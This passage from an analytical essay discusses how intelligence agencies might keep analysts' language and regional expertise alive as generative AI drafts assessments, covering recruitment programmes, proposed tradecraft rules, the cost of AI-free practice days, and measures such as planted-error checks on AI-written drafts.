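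Of the 6,130 people in the office's award programmes whose service deadline had passed by September 2025, 84% had completed or begun their required service. Since 1994, recipients have filled 1,665 positions in the State Department but only 353 that the office lists under the intelligence community, although some of the 1,729 in the defence department may also have involved intelligence. These figures don't show how many recipients would have joined the government without an award, or how many stayed after their required year.

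The awards reflect both students' interests and the government's needs. In 2025, 99 recipients chose East Asia and the Pacific, while 19 chose the Middle East and North Africa. An agency worried about a particular language could pay a university to keep a course open even when few students apply. The same defence office already pays universities to teach languages and regional studies to serving personnel, which helps existing specialists as well as recruits. Universities can also employ scholars who read the original sources every day and have no reason to defend an agency's past judgements.

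### What professionals propose

Debora Pfaff, the National Intelligence University professor whose article in the CIA's journal raised concerns about mentoring, makes five recommendations. Some would do more than others to preserve expertise.

| Pfaff's recommendation | Likely effect on knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|
| State which parts of a paper came from AI and describe the prompts | None directly, though reviewers would know what to check |
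| Require dissent, devil's advocacy and alternative analysis | Gives specialists practice if they return to the evidence |
| Use several AI models together with human judgement | None unless people investigate why the models disagree |
| Teach analysts about AI's errors, bias and overconfidence | None |
| Keep logs and review cases in which AI contributed to a mistake | Some, if analysts study what they missed |

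Using several models is probably the cheapest of these measures, but models can share mistakes, and checking one model against another does not help an analyst maintain their Persian. An agency could get more from this measure by sending the cases on which the models disagree to specialists who have not seen any of the models' answers. The specialists would then get their unaided practice on hard questions instead of random ones.

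McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, proposed amending the US intelligence directive on analytic standards, which grew out of the failures of the 2002 estimate on Iraq. The amendment would require analysts who use generative AI to rely on "their own, independent judgment" and be able to explain their reasoning. McMahon, a senior government analyst, also wanted AI training across the agencies and a standing group to study how AI affected analysis. He suggested that one committee imagine how agencies might use AI in a crisis and that another work out how this could lead to failure.

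A more recent opinion article in The Cipher Brief says that a new intelligence directive on AI has started to update the standards. The article argues that the standards should cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts, and the reasons for choosing a model.

Such rules make clear who is responsible for an assessment, but an analyst cannot follow a rule to use independent judgement if she no longer knows enough to judge for herself. McMahon himself expected that it might become difficult to separate an AI's suggestions from the analyst's own thinking.

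Ellison argues that all-source analysts need to understand AI's limits but don't need the computing and statistical skills to build or operate it. They should be able to ask what questions a tool can answer, whether its training data resemble the case at hand, and what its output means. This is a more modest demand than the CIA's wish for a workforce with more technical background, and it would leave more time for languages and regional study. But Ellison's essay has not been peer reviewed and reports no test of such training. The survey on automation bias suggested that a short course could even do harm.

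Training analysts in how AI works is still useful, because specialists who know a country well may trust a system they don't understand. It cannot replace knowledge of the subject, though. An analyst who has learned that AI invents facts will be suspicious of everything it writes about Niger, but must know Niger's government to see which official has the wrong title.

### Would rivals pull ahead?

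The main objection to having analysts work without AI is that it is slow. A foreign intelligence service that skips this unaided work can cover more subjects and report sooner, and leaders may stop waiting for assessments from an agency that still does it.

By a rough estimate, practicing without AI would not cost much. Suppose each analyst on a team of 20 works 220 days a year and spends 12 of them without AI. The team gives up 240 working days, or 5.5% of its time, which is about a year's work for 1.1 analysts. At $250,000 per analyst, that is about $270,000 a year.

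The loss is smaller if the team can use the work it produces on practice days without AI. If AI raises an analyst's output by 30%, a day without it yields 77% as much as a day with it, and the team's annual output falls by 1.3%. If AI triples output, the loss is 3.6%. The loss approaches 5.5% as AI becomes more useful, but it cannot exceed that unless practice also disrupts other work.

Practice doesn't have to delay urgent reports either. Colleagues can handle that day's news with AI, and managers can postpone practice during a crisis, as long as they reschedule the missed days. Otherwise a busy office will always have a reason to postpone. Delay is a more serious concern in work such as spotting missile launches, where a few minutes matter, so staff there should practise in exercises and not during live operations.

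It is unclear whether one day a month would be enough. No study supports this number for analysts, so the aviation regulator's warning about quotas applies here too. An agency could find out by randomly assigning some teams to one day a month, others to three and the rest to none, then testing all of them after a year or two.

### What an agency could measure

An agency that wants to know whether its expertise is declining could track five things.

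| Indicator | What a decline could mean | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests without AI | Skill decay, or trainees who never learned | People prepare for a familiar test |
| Share of planted errors that reviewers catch | Weaker checks | Reviewers look harder when they expect a test |
| Specialists per region | Attrition or unfilled posts | A total can hide that one person covers a whole country |
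| Years of experience | Loss of senior staff | The average can rise when hiring stops |
| Share of dissents that begin with a person | Analysts who have stopped questioning assessments | AI may simply be raising more doubts |

Some data on staff skills already exist. The office that runs the Boren awards says it tracks more than 330,000 language capabilities among military and civilian staff in near real time. Tests of judgement would be harder to design. The aviation regulator says pilots know their standard exercises so well that these may not measure true skill, and it recommends adding unexpected situations. An agency could likewise test analysts on an obscure case they had not studied.

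Planting errors in machine-written drafts comes closest to measuring whether reviewers can check the drafts independently. Someone would insert a false statement, see whether the reviewer noticed it, and remove it before the paper went out. Some errors should be ones that only a specialist would recognise, such as a reference to an outdated law.

Small samples would reveal only large changes. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. That is precise enough to distinguish a competent team from one that catches a fifth of errors, but to detect a fall from 60% to 50% reliably, the agency would need nearly 400 planted errors before the change and as many after it. It would have to combine results from many teams, which would also make it easier to keep the results out of individual appraisals.

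Average experience is the easiest of these figures to misread because it can rise while an agency is losing specialists. In the workforce example, the average specialist has been qualified for 11.5 years before managers cut hiring. By year 12, the corps has shrunk from 600 people to 498, but the average has risen to 13.5 years because fewer newcomers are joining. The agency should therefore count its specialists at each career stage, including trainees, in every region.

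A ministry or agency should record who first raised each dissent and on what evidence, and later note whether the objection was right. A target for the number of human dissents would only encourage analysts to object to trivial points. If nobody in an office has objected to an AI-written judgement for a year, the office's managers could plant a serious error in one to see whether anyone objects.
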